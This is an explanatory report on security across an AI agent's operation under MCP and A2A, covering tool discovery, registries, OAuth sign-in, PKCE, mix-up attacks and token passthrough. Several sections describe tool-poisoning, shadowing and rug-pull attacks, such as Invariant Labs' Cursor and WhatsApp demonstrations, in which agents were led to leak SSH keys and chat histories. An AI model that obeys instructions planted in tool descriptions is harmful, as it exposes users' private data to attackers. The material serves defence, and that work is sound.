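# Security across an AI agent's operation: finding tools, proving identity, carrying out tasks and communicating with other agents

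## What happens between a request to an agent and the finished task?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search, a payment or an edit to a file. With the right tools, an agent can buy a flight that a chatbot without tools could only describe. This raises the security stakes, because an agent's bad decision can spend money, delete files or send private messages to strangers, whereas a chatbot's bad answer misleads a reader.

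Between a request and the finished task, an agent finds tools, proves its identity to the services behind them, carries out the task and communicates with other agents. These four stages make up its operational chain. Much of this work uses two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks.

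### One trip through the four stages

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guidance sheet issued in May 2026, describes a travel assistant. The user types a few words about an international trip, and the assistant works out the user's location, the local time and the nearest international airport. It then looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. It doesn't sign in to an account, pay for anything or consult another agent. The version below adds those three steps because the example would otherwise leave out half of the operational chain.

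Suppose a user wants to spend a week in Tokyo. Each MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents through MCP) supplies a list of its tools, with each tool's name, expected inputs and a description in ordinary language. The assistant passes these descriptions to the model, which picks a flight search tool because its description fits the request. No programmer wrote a rule that sends flight questions to that tool.

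Next the assistant needs access to the user's airline account. It usually gets this through OAuth, a web standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on an account held with another. The user signs in on the airline's own page, so the assistant never receives the password. Once the user consents, the airline issues an access token, a string that the assistant attaches to its later requests.

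The assistant then carries out the task in a loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps: the model sees the tool definitions and emits a structured call, the surrounding program executes it, and the result may shape the model's next step. The assistant searches, reads the fares, tries other dates, and finally calls the booking tool with a passenger name, a flight and a means of payment. Even a simple request can take several calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of preparing for a meeting, which may require separate calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store.

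The NSA's assistant answers the remaining visa question with a tool, but here the assistant passes it to a second agent, run by a visa service. The assistant first reads that agent's card, a document that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. It then sends the question over A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that no person needs to arrange the handover.

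When arranging a trip, a sensible agent would settle the visa before paying for the flight. The stages are kinds of work that can come in any order, and a long task goes through some of them many times.

### Host, client and server

MCP splits the assistant's side of the exchange into a host and its clients. The host is the application the user interacts with. It coordinates the model, obtains the user's consent and keeps the whole conversation. The host creates one client for each MCP server, and each client communicates only with its server. The server may be a program on the user's computer or a remote service, and it can provide tools, data and ready-made prompts.

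According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the full conversation or see into other servers. So the airline's server gets a route and some dates but not the user's email, even if the same assistant is also connected to an email server, because anything that passes between the two servers has to go through the host. MCP has also been stateless since its July 2026 revision, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes. Each request carries what the server needs to process it, so any available copy of the server can answer.

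The NSA's sheet describes the MCP server as the orchestrator, which matches incoming requests to tools, whereas the documentation assigns coordination to the host. This difference affects where to put a safeguard. According to the documentation, only the host has access to the user's request, the user's consent and the results from every server, so it is the natural place to detect that a flight search has turned into a request for somebody's inbox. Whether a given host does so depends on the people who built it. The NSA quotes the documentation's statement that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

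Servers that are isolated from one another can still access the user's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that a local MCP server runs with the user's own account permissions. A local calendar server could therefore open the user's tax returns unless another control on the machine stops it.

A host can see less of another agent than of a tool. When it calls a flight search, it knows the function's name and inputs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden and the caller gets a card, a task number and a series of progress states. The distinction between tools and agents is not sharp, though. In November 2026 Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced features that let an MCP server supply guidance for multi-step work, take on long jobs and request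 input along the way. The company wrote that these features let Claude work with a server "more like it works with another agent".

### Who is asking, and may they?

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, an airline may be certain that a request comes from a user's assistant without knowing whether the user wanted business class, or a second ticket in another person's name.

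An access token ties a request to an account, and its scope lists the actions it permits, such as searching for and booking flights but not changing the account's email address. MCP implementations frequently rely on bearer tokens, according to the NSA, and a bearer token works for whoever holds it. A thief who copies the token can book flights until it expires or the airline cancels it. Even when the token hasn't been stolen, a scope that allows booking doesn't record which trip the user wanted.

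### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A valid token and a correctly formed request don't show why an agent made the request. With ordinary software, the reason is usually in the code. Ordinary programs can also keep commands separate from data. A well-built database query, for example, stores a customer's name as text and never runs it as a command, whatever words it contains.

A language model has no such second channel. It takes in a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to access tokens) that contains the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the airline's fares and the visa agent's answer. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page. But the model has only a learned tendency to follow those markers. No mechanism inside it guarantees that it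 will, and unfamiliar wording can defeat the tendency.

A useful agent has to let what it reads change what it does, so removing everything that looks like an instruction would not solve the problem. If the visa service replies that visitors must hold a return ticket, the assistant should book a return. A hostile line in a hotel listing, addressed to any agent that reads it, reaches the model by the same path and in the same form. If the agent obeys that line, this is indirect prompt injection, the general name for an agent following instructions hidden in material it reads.

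This gives every tool a double role, as Surapani and colleagues observe. For example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which is also full of text that outsiders wrote. A permission check controls whether the agent can read the inbox but doesn't protect it from that text.

### How widely people use these protocols

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Developers use these kits to build clients and servers. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the figure is a better guide to the trend than to the number of people or agents involved.

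Counts of tool calls reflect actual use more closely. The Agentic AI Foundation says that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026 and more than doubled in August alone. It gives no absolute number, and the January count may have been small. The available measure of A2A use is even weaker. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations by April 2026 and mentions production use in several industries, but an organisation can support a standard without sending much traffic over it.

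For security, what the tools can do matters at least as much as how many there are. The best evidence on what they can do comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein began with 73,338 candidate MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry (a directory that lists tools or agents so that others can find them). Filtering left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

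Stein then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. For example, an agent uses a perception tool to search for flights and an action tool to book one. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

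"Use" in that finding means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads don't measure how often an agent calls a tool after it is installed. The data also omit remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. An AI model sorted the tools into three categories, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools and about 65% of the downloads. The 65% is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to blame on sorting errors alone, so developers who install agent tools do favour the ones that change things. The tool count is surely out of date, since it stops in February 2026 and MCP has grown enormously since.

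### Lifecycle security and the NSA's claim

Specialists in agent security often call for protection across the whole lifecycle, but they do not all mean the same thing by "lifecycle". A product's life runs from design through development and deployment to operation, over months or years. The operational chain is part of the last phase, and the travel assistant goes through it every time somebody asks for a trip.

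AgentWard, a defence architecture from April 2026, uses "lifecycle" for the agent's run. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, divide that run into five stages:

- initialization, when the agent loads its configuration, plugins and skills
- input, when prompts, web pages and tool results enter its working context
- memory, when it stores and retrieves what it has learned
- decision, when the model forms a plan and selects tools
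- execution, when the plan turns into actions with outside effects

AgentWard's initialization stage roughly matches finding tools in the operational chain, and its execution stage matches carrying out the task. Memory and decision have no stage of their own in the operational chain, because they happen inside the agent. AgentWard has no separate stage for proving identity or dealing with other agents, the steps that involve other organisations. Its stages are useful for working out what went wrong inside one agent, while the operational chain is better for following a request from one party to the next.

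Zhang and colleagues argue that many attacks do not stay in the stage where they begin, a point that depends little on how the stages are divided. For example, an agent can receive malicious text as input, save it to memory and retrieve it during a later task, with the harm showing only when the agent acts.

The NSA makes the broadest version of this argument. In its sheet, it names three risks in particular: agents call new tools while running, one agent accepts another's output without checking it, and context leaks or blends between tasks. The NSA holds that these cannot be patched one interface at a time and require reworking "the entire lifecycle", which in the sheet includes protocol design, runtime coordination and long-term monitoring, and so covers both meanings of the word. It therefore says organisations must secure the agentic environment as a continuum, because "misaligned assumptions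 or subtle inconsistencies at any stage can propagate and compound" until an attacker can exploit them.

The NSA's sheet lists cases in which faults travelled between stages, so that part of its argument is easy to accept. Its stronger claim is that separate checks, each sound in itself, will not add up to a secure system. The NSA offers a catalogue of incidents but no test of this claim, and much of its own advice consists of measures for single points, such as validating inputs and sandboxing tools. A failure in which every stage had a working check and harm still happened would support the claim. If most of the known incidents happened because somebody left out a check, the case for a continuum is much weaker, and the first remedy is to add the missing checks.

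## How does an agent find its tools, and how can it be misled?

In the travel example, the assistant picked a flight search tool because its description fit the request. The server's developer writes that description, and MCP has no way to check that it is truthful. Many of the attacks on this stage exploit this lack of verification.

### From a server's list to a model's choice

Discovery starts when the client asks a server for its tools. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry in the server's list has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines what the tool accepts, such as a departure airport and a date. An entry can also include a display title, an icon, an output schema, and annotations, which are short labels for the tool's behaviour.

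The host puts these entries into the model's context, next to the user's request and the entries from every other connected server, and the model chooses among them.

A server may add, withdraw or rewrite the tools on its list over time. It may also offer different tools to callers with different permissions. For example, a user who can only search for flights would not see the booking tool. When the list changes, a server that supports change notices should send one to the clients that asked for them, and those clients then fetch the new list. The specification's diagram of this exchange shows no step in which a person approves the new list before the model reads it.

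The specification recommends that applications show users which tools are available to the model and ask for confirmation before operations. It uses "should" for these measures and "must" for requirements, so a developer can leave out both measures and still follow the protocol.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, traces a family of attacks to the description field. This field holds free text that the protocol doesn't validate and most monitoring systems never see. The input schema has the same weakness, because each input can have its own description. Anyone who can edit this text can influence the agent without changing its code.

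### What a registry checks

Before any of this happens, somebody has to choose the server, often from a registry. The official MCP Registry, in preview as of July 2026, records each public server's name, where to get it and how to start it. The code is elsewhere, either on a package registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software, or on the publisher's own machines. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the service mainly as a source for marketplaces, which copy its records and can add ratings or choose which servers to list.

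The registry does verify that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name. The Model Context Protocol publishing guide gives the example io.github.alice/weather-server, a name that only the owner of the GitHub account "alice" can use. Likewise, a stranger can't publish under an airline's web domain without proving control of it. But publishers choose the words after the slash, so a stranger with a new GitHub account could still put the airline's name there.

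The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leaves scanning for dangerous code to the package registries and marketplaces. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't function, but they keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its record as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to drop the server too.

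Publishers can't edit a version's record once it is in the registry, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. This offers limited protection with remote servers, because a remote server's record mostly contains its address, and the server at that address can later return a different list of tools.

Some marketplaces check more. *Registry-level MCP security* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Smithery registry began running MCP-Scan, a scanner from the security company Invariant Labs, on every server it lists. Smithery publishes the results on each server's page, where users can read them before connecting.

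### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's own description. Invariant Labs named the attack on 1 April 2025 and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding agent. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a server with a tool for adding two numbers, whose description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass on their contents as an extra input. Cursor sent the server an SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and a configuration file of the kind that often holds credentials for other MCP servers. Cursor had asked the user to confirm the call, but the part of the input containing the key wasn't visible in the dialog.

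The attack works because the user typically sees only a tool's name and a simplified summary, while the model gets the full description. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as which date format to use, so the model can't simply ignore every instruction it finds there.

A poisoned tool can do harm without running. In a second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious one, whose tool description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. The attack didn't break MCP's rule that servers stay isolated from each other, because the malicious server never accessed the trusted one. Both tool descriptions were in the model's context, which all the servers share.

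Such attacks can succeed, but how often they do is less clear. Shen and colleagues point to two collections of tests: one by Guo and colleagues with 31 attacks, and the MCP Security Bench, which sorts attacks into 12 types. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, a blog article, cites a January 2026 paper in which automated poisoning succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. That figure is second-hand, and it is a maximum, so the typical agent may have done much better. It also predates the models that agents now use, so it does not measure their failure rate.

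Connecting to a hostile server can be dangerous even if the model resists every malicious instruction it reads. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer while the client was still looking up how to sign in.

### Colliding names and familiar names

MCP tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and a host connected to both has to tell them apart. The specification recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server, but warns against using the server's stated name, because two servers can share that as well.

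Tool names can collide without an attacker. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on Cursor's support forum, describes a user who had connected both GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, which each offered a file-reading tool with the same name. Cursor sent a request meant for Obsidian to GitHub's tool, which rejected it because a required input was missing. If the two tools had accepted the same inputs, GitHub would have received the request and might have answered it.

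Attackers can cause the same confusion on purpose. The NSA reports that some MCP systems look up tool names automatically in public registries or among local modules, and that malicious actors used matching names to get their own code loaded.

In squatting, an attacker publishes a tool under a familiar name, or one very close to it, and waits for people to install it. It works when people check a tool's name but not who published it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists squatting among the risks of third-party components.

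The best-known case involved Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so someone else was able to publish a package there called postmark-mcp. They released 15 versions that built up trust, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and describes the package, which the security company Koi Security discovered, as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had copied Postmark's real project from GitHub and added a single line.

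The number of victims is unknown. Koi Security put the downloads at 1,500 a week, while Paubox gave a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads happened within about a week. A total for the whole package would also include downloads of earlier versions, and one user can download a package many times.

The package's code carried out the theft, so the attacker did not need to deceive the model. An agent could choose the email tool for good reasons, fill in the right recipient and still leak the message. A scanner that read only tool descriptions would probably have found nothing wrong.

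There is less evidence of poisoned descriptions in marketplaces. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of such cases on Smithery and on another registry, Glama. These reports show that the problem has reached marketplaces, but not how common it is.

### Descriptions that sell the tool

A description can also mislead without hiding any instruction. If two servers offer equally good flight searches and one describes its tool as the fastest and most trusted, the model may prefer that one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, although they cite no experiment or figure. The cause is a conflict of interest, because the party that benefits from the model's choice also writes the description the model uses to choose.

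The harm can range from a slightly worse flight search to sending requests to a hostile server that would not otherwise have received them. Registry moderation is unlikely to help much, because the official registry's spam rules cover descriptions stuffed with marketing copy when the tool does something unrelated, but don't mention boastful descriptions of tools that work.

The guidance recommends a standard format for tool descriptions that leaves out persuasive language. An organisation can require this format only on the servers it runs, but it could rewrite outside publishers' descriptions before its agents read them.

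### Definitions that change after approval

A tool's description may be accurate when someone reads it but become inaccurate later. According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often change what it does or what data it accesses without asking for approval again. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull".

Microsoft (2026) works through an example in a finance department. A team builds an agent to help with invoices and connects it to a third-party server that validates bank details. The team approves the server without a separate security review. Later, an update rewrites the tool description that the model reads but leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a normal answer but also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server.

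This scenario is constructed, but Microsoft writes that attackers used the underlying techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. Microsoft stresses that each action was legitimate on its own: the tool had approval, the analyst had permission to read the invoices, and the data went to a server on the approved list. But nobody reviewed the changed description, and the agent was free to send far more than bank details. The company could add checks for both, so the example is weaker support than it seems for the NSA's view that separate checks don't add up to a secure system.

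### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week after its first notice, Invariant Labs showed how a changed definition and shadowing work together. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), it connected an agent to two servers. One was trusted and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

The fact tool had a harmless description when the user installed and approved it. When the server started a second time, it supplied a new description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. The attack didn't require the agent to call the fact tool. When the agent next sent a message for the user, it addressed the message to the attacker's number and included the chat history it had already loaded. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the messages, because the agent had the user's own access to them and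 sent them through WhatsApp itself. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the server only had to supply text.

The user had two chances to stop this. The first was the approval at installation, but the user approved the harmless description, and the clients that Invariant looked at didn't notify users when a description changed. The second was when Cursor displayed a dialog to confirm the outgoing message. It showed an unfamiliar phone number and the innocent beginning of the message, but the stolen text was out of view. A careful user might have questioned the number, but a dialog that hides most of the message is a poor check, however attentive the user is.

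Invariant doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration proves that the attack was possible with the agents of April 2025, but not how often it works. The researchers also got an agent to leak WhatsApp contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a message containing instructions, but they found this somewhat harder. They suggest that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions. If so, an attacker gains more by poisoning a tool's description than its results.

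### Why annotations are only hints

MCP does have a standard way for a server to declare that a tool is risky. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four behavioural annotations, each of which is either true or false:

- read-only: the tool doesn't modify its environment
- destructive: its changes may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to adding to them
- idempotent: repeating the same call is safe
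- open-world: the tool deals with outside parties or content

If a server leaves them out, the client should assume the least safe value for all four. A client might let the assistant run a read-only flight search without interruption, but ask the user before a tool cancels a booking.

But each server writes the annotations for its own tools, so it can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling the annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

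A client can more safely believe an unknown server's warnings than its reassurances. If the server marks a tool as destructive, the client loses little by asking the user before running it, but a read-only label alone is not enough reason to skip asking. According to the blog post, most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no finer distinction.

Even a truthful annotation describes only one tool. A tool that searches email is much more dangerous in a session where another tool reads web pages and a third can send data out, because hostile instructions on a page could lead the agent to forward the emails. Annotations can help a client notice such combinations, but the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that data can't leave, since these work even if the server's claims about itself are false.

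### Defences and their limits

**Approved lists.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, and verify these regularly. Microsoft also recommends enabling individual tools rather than everything a server offers. The NSA advises caution about letting agents discover tools as they run unless something verifies where those tools come from. An approved list keeps out unknown servers, but it reduces the flexibility that makes MCP attractive. It doesn't help when an approved server becomes malicious, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

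A client can stay on a reviewed version of a tool until somebody reviews the next one. Users who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the backdoor. But they would also have missed any later security fixes, so this only works well if somebody keeps reviewing updates. It also offers little protection against a remote server, whose operator can replace the code without the client downloading anything.

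**Hashes of tool descriptions.** Invariant Labs recommends checking a tool's description against a hash, a short value computed from the text that changes if even one character does. The client saves the hash at approval and checks the description against it before each use. This would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, if the client then stopped and asked for a new approval. A matching hash doesn't show that the original description was safe, and the check doesn't cover the code behind the description, where the postmark-mcp theft took place. Harmless edits also change the hash, so somebody has to read each change, and Microsoft advises treating it as seriously as a change to the agent's standing instructions.

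**Scanners** can search tool descriptions for commands that don't belong there, and Microsoft recommends one of its own products for this. They are useful against crude attacks, but they face the same problem as the model, because ordinary usage notes are also instructions and a well-written attack can resemble them.

**Signatures and publisher checks.** A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Shen and colleagues note that MCP requires neither cryptographic identity for servers nor integrity protection for their content, and they recommend signed tool lists. Signatures would stop a third party from tampering with an honest publisher's tools, but the dishonest publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all sixteen of its versions. Checking whose key or account it was would have helped in that case, and Postmark now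 tells customers to use only the packages listed in its official documentation.

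## How does a tool server check who is calling?

Users can learn who is behind a server from a publisher check. A remote MCP server also needs to identify its callers, because anyone on the internet can send it a request, and the request alone doesn't show who sent it. MCP uses OAuth for this. An authorization server handles the sign-in and issues an access token, and the MCP server only has to check the token. The two servers can belong to the same company or to different ones. An airline, for example, could use the sign-in page its customers already know.

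### Signing in to a remote server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out the sequence. For the travel assistant and the airline, it works like this:

1. The assistant sends the airline's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a short document that names its authorization server. The refusal may also list the scopes that the request needs.
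2. The assistant reads the document and asks the authorization server for its details, such as where users sign in and where clients collect tokens.
3. The assistant identifies itself with a client ID, which tells the authorization server what program is asking.
4. The assistant opens the airline's sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in and agrees to let the assistant search for flights and book them.
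5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
6. The assistant sends the code to the authorization server and gets an access token in return.
7. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached. The MCP server checks the token before doing anything else, and does so again for every later request.

The one-time code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless without a secret that only the assistant has. The assistant generates this secret at random before opening the browser and gives the authorization server only a hash of it. When the assistant exchanges the code for a token, it sends the secret itself, and the server checks that it produces the same hash. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to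 use PKCE, and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

PKCE proves that the program finishing the exchange is the one that started it, but not which program that is, so the client ID needs separate checks.

The early steps are also risky for the client because it has to follow addresses from a server it has no reason to trust yet, as the flaw in mcp-remote showed.

### What the token contains

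Suppose the airline's authorization server issues the assistant a token with these invented details:

| Field | Value | What checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | login.airline.example | A stranger's authorization server granting access to the airline |
| Audience | mcp.airline.example | Someone using a token meant for another service, such as a hotel site, at the airline |
| Scope | flights:search, bookings:create | The assistant changing the account's email address |
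| Expiry | 5 December 2026, 15:30 UTC | A thief using a copied token indefinitely |

These checks are useful only if nobody can alter the fields. Many authorization servers sign their tokens so that the MCP server can detect a change. Others issue a random string, which the MCP server sends to the authorization server to look up what it stands for. MCP's rules allow both, since a server may read the audience from the token or verify it in some other way.

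**Audience.** To set the token's audience, the client must name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it sends the user to sign in and when it exchanges the code. This rule is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the changelog for June 2025. If the user connects the assistant to a malicious hotel server, the token for that server names the hotel, so the airline will refuse it. Some authorization servers ignore the client's request and issue tokens without an audience. The MCP server must then reject the token unless it can confirm in another way that the token was meant for it.

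Clients should request only the scopes they need, but a general-purpose client rarely knows which those are. It uses the scopes listed in the server's first refusal or, if the refusal lists none, requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every scope in it, those clients will request full access on first contact.

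If the assistant later needs to cancel a booking, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The assistant then asks for a new token. Under the July 2026 rules, it should request the old scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. However, a long task can then end with a token that permits far more than its last step requires.

**Expiry.** An access token might last only 15 minutes, according to the software company Arcade. Planning a trip can take longer, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. A refresh token usually lasts longer, so it is more useful to a thief. Many clients are "public", meaning they can't keep a secret of their own. An app that anyone can download and inspect is one example. The authorization server must rotate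 these clients' refresh tokens, replacing each one when it is used. A thief's copy then stops working as soon as the real client uses the original.

### How an unknown client registers

Developers traditionally register a program with each service in advance and receive a client ID. This doesn't suit MCP, because a user can connect a client to a server that didn't exist when the developer released the client. Slides from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describe the same problem for apps that connect to Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers and has no central place to register.

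MCP's first solution was Dynamic Client Registration. The client sends the authorization server its name and its redirect addresses, where the browser may deliver the one-time code, and the server responds by creating a client ID. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) points out that the server then has to maintain a database with no upper limit, decide when entries expire, and trust the information each client supplies about itself. A stranger could register a program as "Travel Assistant", and the user would see that name on the consent page.

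Carleton and Parecki proposed Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The client ID is a web address where the client's developer publishes a short document containing the client's name and redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly. It must also send codes only to redirect addresses listed in the document.

A stranger can still name a program "Travel Assistant", but can't publish its document on the real developer's domain. The operator of an authorization server can accept clients from any domain or only from domains it trusts. Carleton and Parecki note that MCP has many more servers than clients, so a list of trusted clients can be fairly short. The authorization server also no longer needs the database, although it should keep temporary copies of the documents.

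In its November 2025 changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025) made these documents a recommended way to register. The July 2026 revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which will remain available for at least twelve months afterward for authorization servers that don't support the newer method. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) still gives first priority to advance registration when the client and server already have a relationship.

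The newer method is weakest for desktop programs, which receive the one-time code at "localhost", an address on the user's own computer. Control of a web domain can't show which program is listening there. A malicious program on the same computer can therefore pose as a genuine client, and the user will see the genuine client's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must show where they will send the code, but this is "localhost" for both the genuine program and the malicious one. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge this weakness and note that Dynamic Client Registration shares it. They suggest that the client's developer could run a service that confirms whether a copy of the program is genuine, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

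Client ID Metadata Documents also create a risk, because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplied. The address could lead to a private administration page inside the company's network, so the authorization server needs to check where it leads before fetching it.

### The mix-up attack

A travel assistant may connect to an airline, several hotels and a visa service, each with its own authorization server. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of these servers may be able to make the assistant send them a one-time code issued by another, such as the airline's. The attacker can then try to exchange that code for access to the user's airline account.

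PKCE doesn't prevent this. A draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that the client acts as if it were dealing with the right server and sends the attacker the PKCE secret along with the code. Naming the intended MCP server doesn't help either if the attacker intercepts the client's request before it reaches the honest authorization server.

The July 2026 revision added a check by the client. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer, which identifies the intended authorization server. An honest authorization server includes its identifier in the response that carries the code. The client compares the two identifiers character by character and must not send the code anywhere if they differ. The MCP server separately checks the issuer field in the token, but only later, when the attacker may already have the code.

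Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the release candidate, describes this check as a protection that takes little effort to add, against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers. The announcement gives no count of real attacks, so the case for the check rests on how MCP clients work and how little effort it takes.

The protection is incomplete because authorization servers "should" include their identifier but don't have to. If a server has advertised that it includes the identifier, the client must reject a response without one; otherwise, the client proceeds. Even a careful client therefore can't protect the user's airline account if the airline's authorization server leaves the identifier out. The maintainers expect to make the identifier compulsory in a future revision.

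The July revision also forbids a client that has registered with one authorization server from reusing those credentials with another. If the airline moves to a new authorization server, the assistant has to register again, unless its client ID is the address of a metadata document, which works with any authorization server.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

The airline's MCP server may need to contact another service, such as a loyalty programme run by a partner company. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token that the assistant sent, a practice called token passthrough.

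One reason is that the loyalty programme might treat a request with a forwarded token as coming from the airline's MCP server, and give it that server's privileges. It might also assume that the airline had already checked the token, when the airline may have been relying on the loyalty programme to do so.

Forwarding the token also defeats the purpose of the audience field. The assistant's token lists the airline's MCP server as its audience, so the loyalty programme could accept it only by ignoring that field. It might then also accept a token stolen from an unrelated hotel site.

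Instead, the airline's MCP server has to act as a client itself and get a separate token from the loyalty programme's authorization server. MCP also restricts the assistant, which may send an MCP server only tokens issued by that server's own authorization server. These rules limit where each token can be used, but they don't determine how much of the user's authority the second token should carry, which is a question of delegation.

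### Five revisions from November 2024 to July 2026

MCP's core protocol originally left out authentication and authorization, though clients and servers could agree on their own methods, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024). Most servers had no remote callers to check. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally.

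The protocol's own changelogs record what followed. Anthropic counts the July 2026 release as the fifth.

| Revision | Changes in authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization in the core protocol |
| March 2025 | Added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, which required PKCE and recommended Dynamic Client Registration |
| June 2025 | Gave MCP servers a standard way to point to their authorization server; required clients to name the server a token is for |
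| November 2025 | Recommended Client ID Metadata Documents; let clients request further scopes as they need them; added a second way to look up an authorization server's details |
| July 2026 | Required clients to check the issuer in a sign-in response when it is present; tied client credentials to the authorization server that issued them; deprecated Dynamic Client Registration |

The June 2025 change made MCP much easier to fit into a company's existing systems. The March version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), allowed a separate authorization server, but its main example had the MCP server handle authorization itself, and clients had to look for the sign-in details at the MCP server's own domain. From June, the MCP server could direct clients to another domain for those details. A developer offering a few flight tools could then leave passwords and consent pages to a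 specialist service.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July 2026 authorization changes as minor, apart from the deprecation. One of the minor changes requires clients using Dynamic Client Registration to state whether they are desktop or web programs, because some authorization servers had assumed that every client was a web program and rejected desktop clients' localhost addresses.

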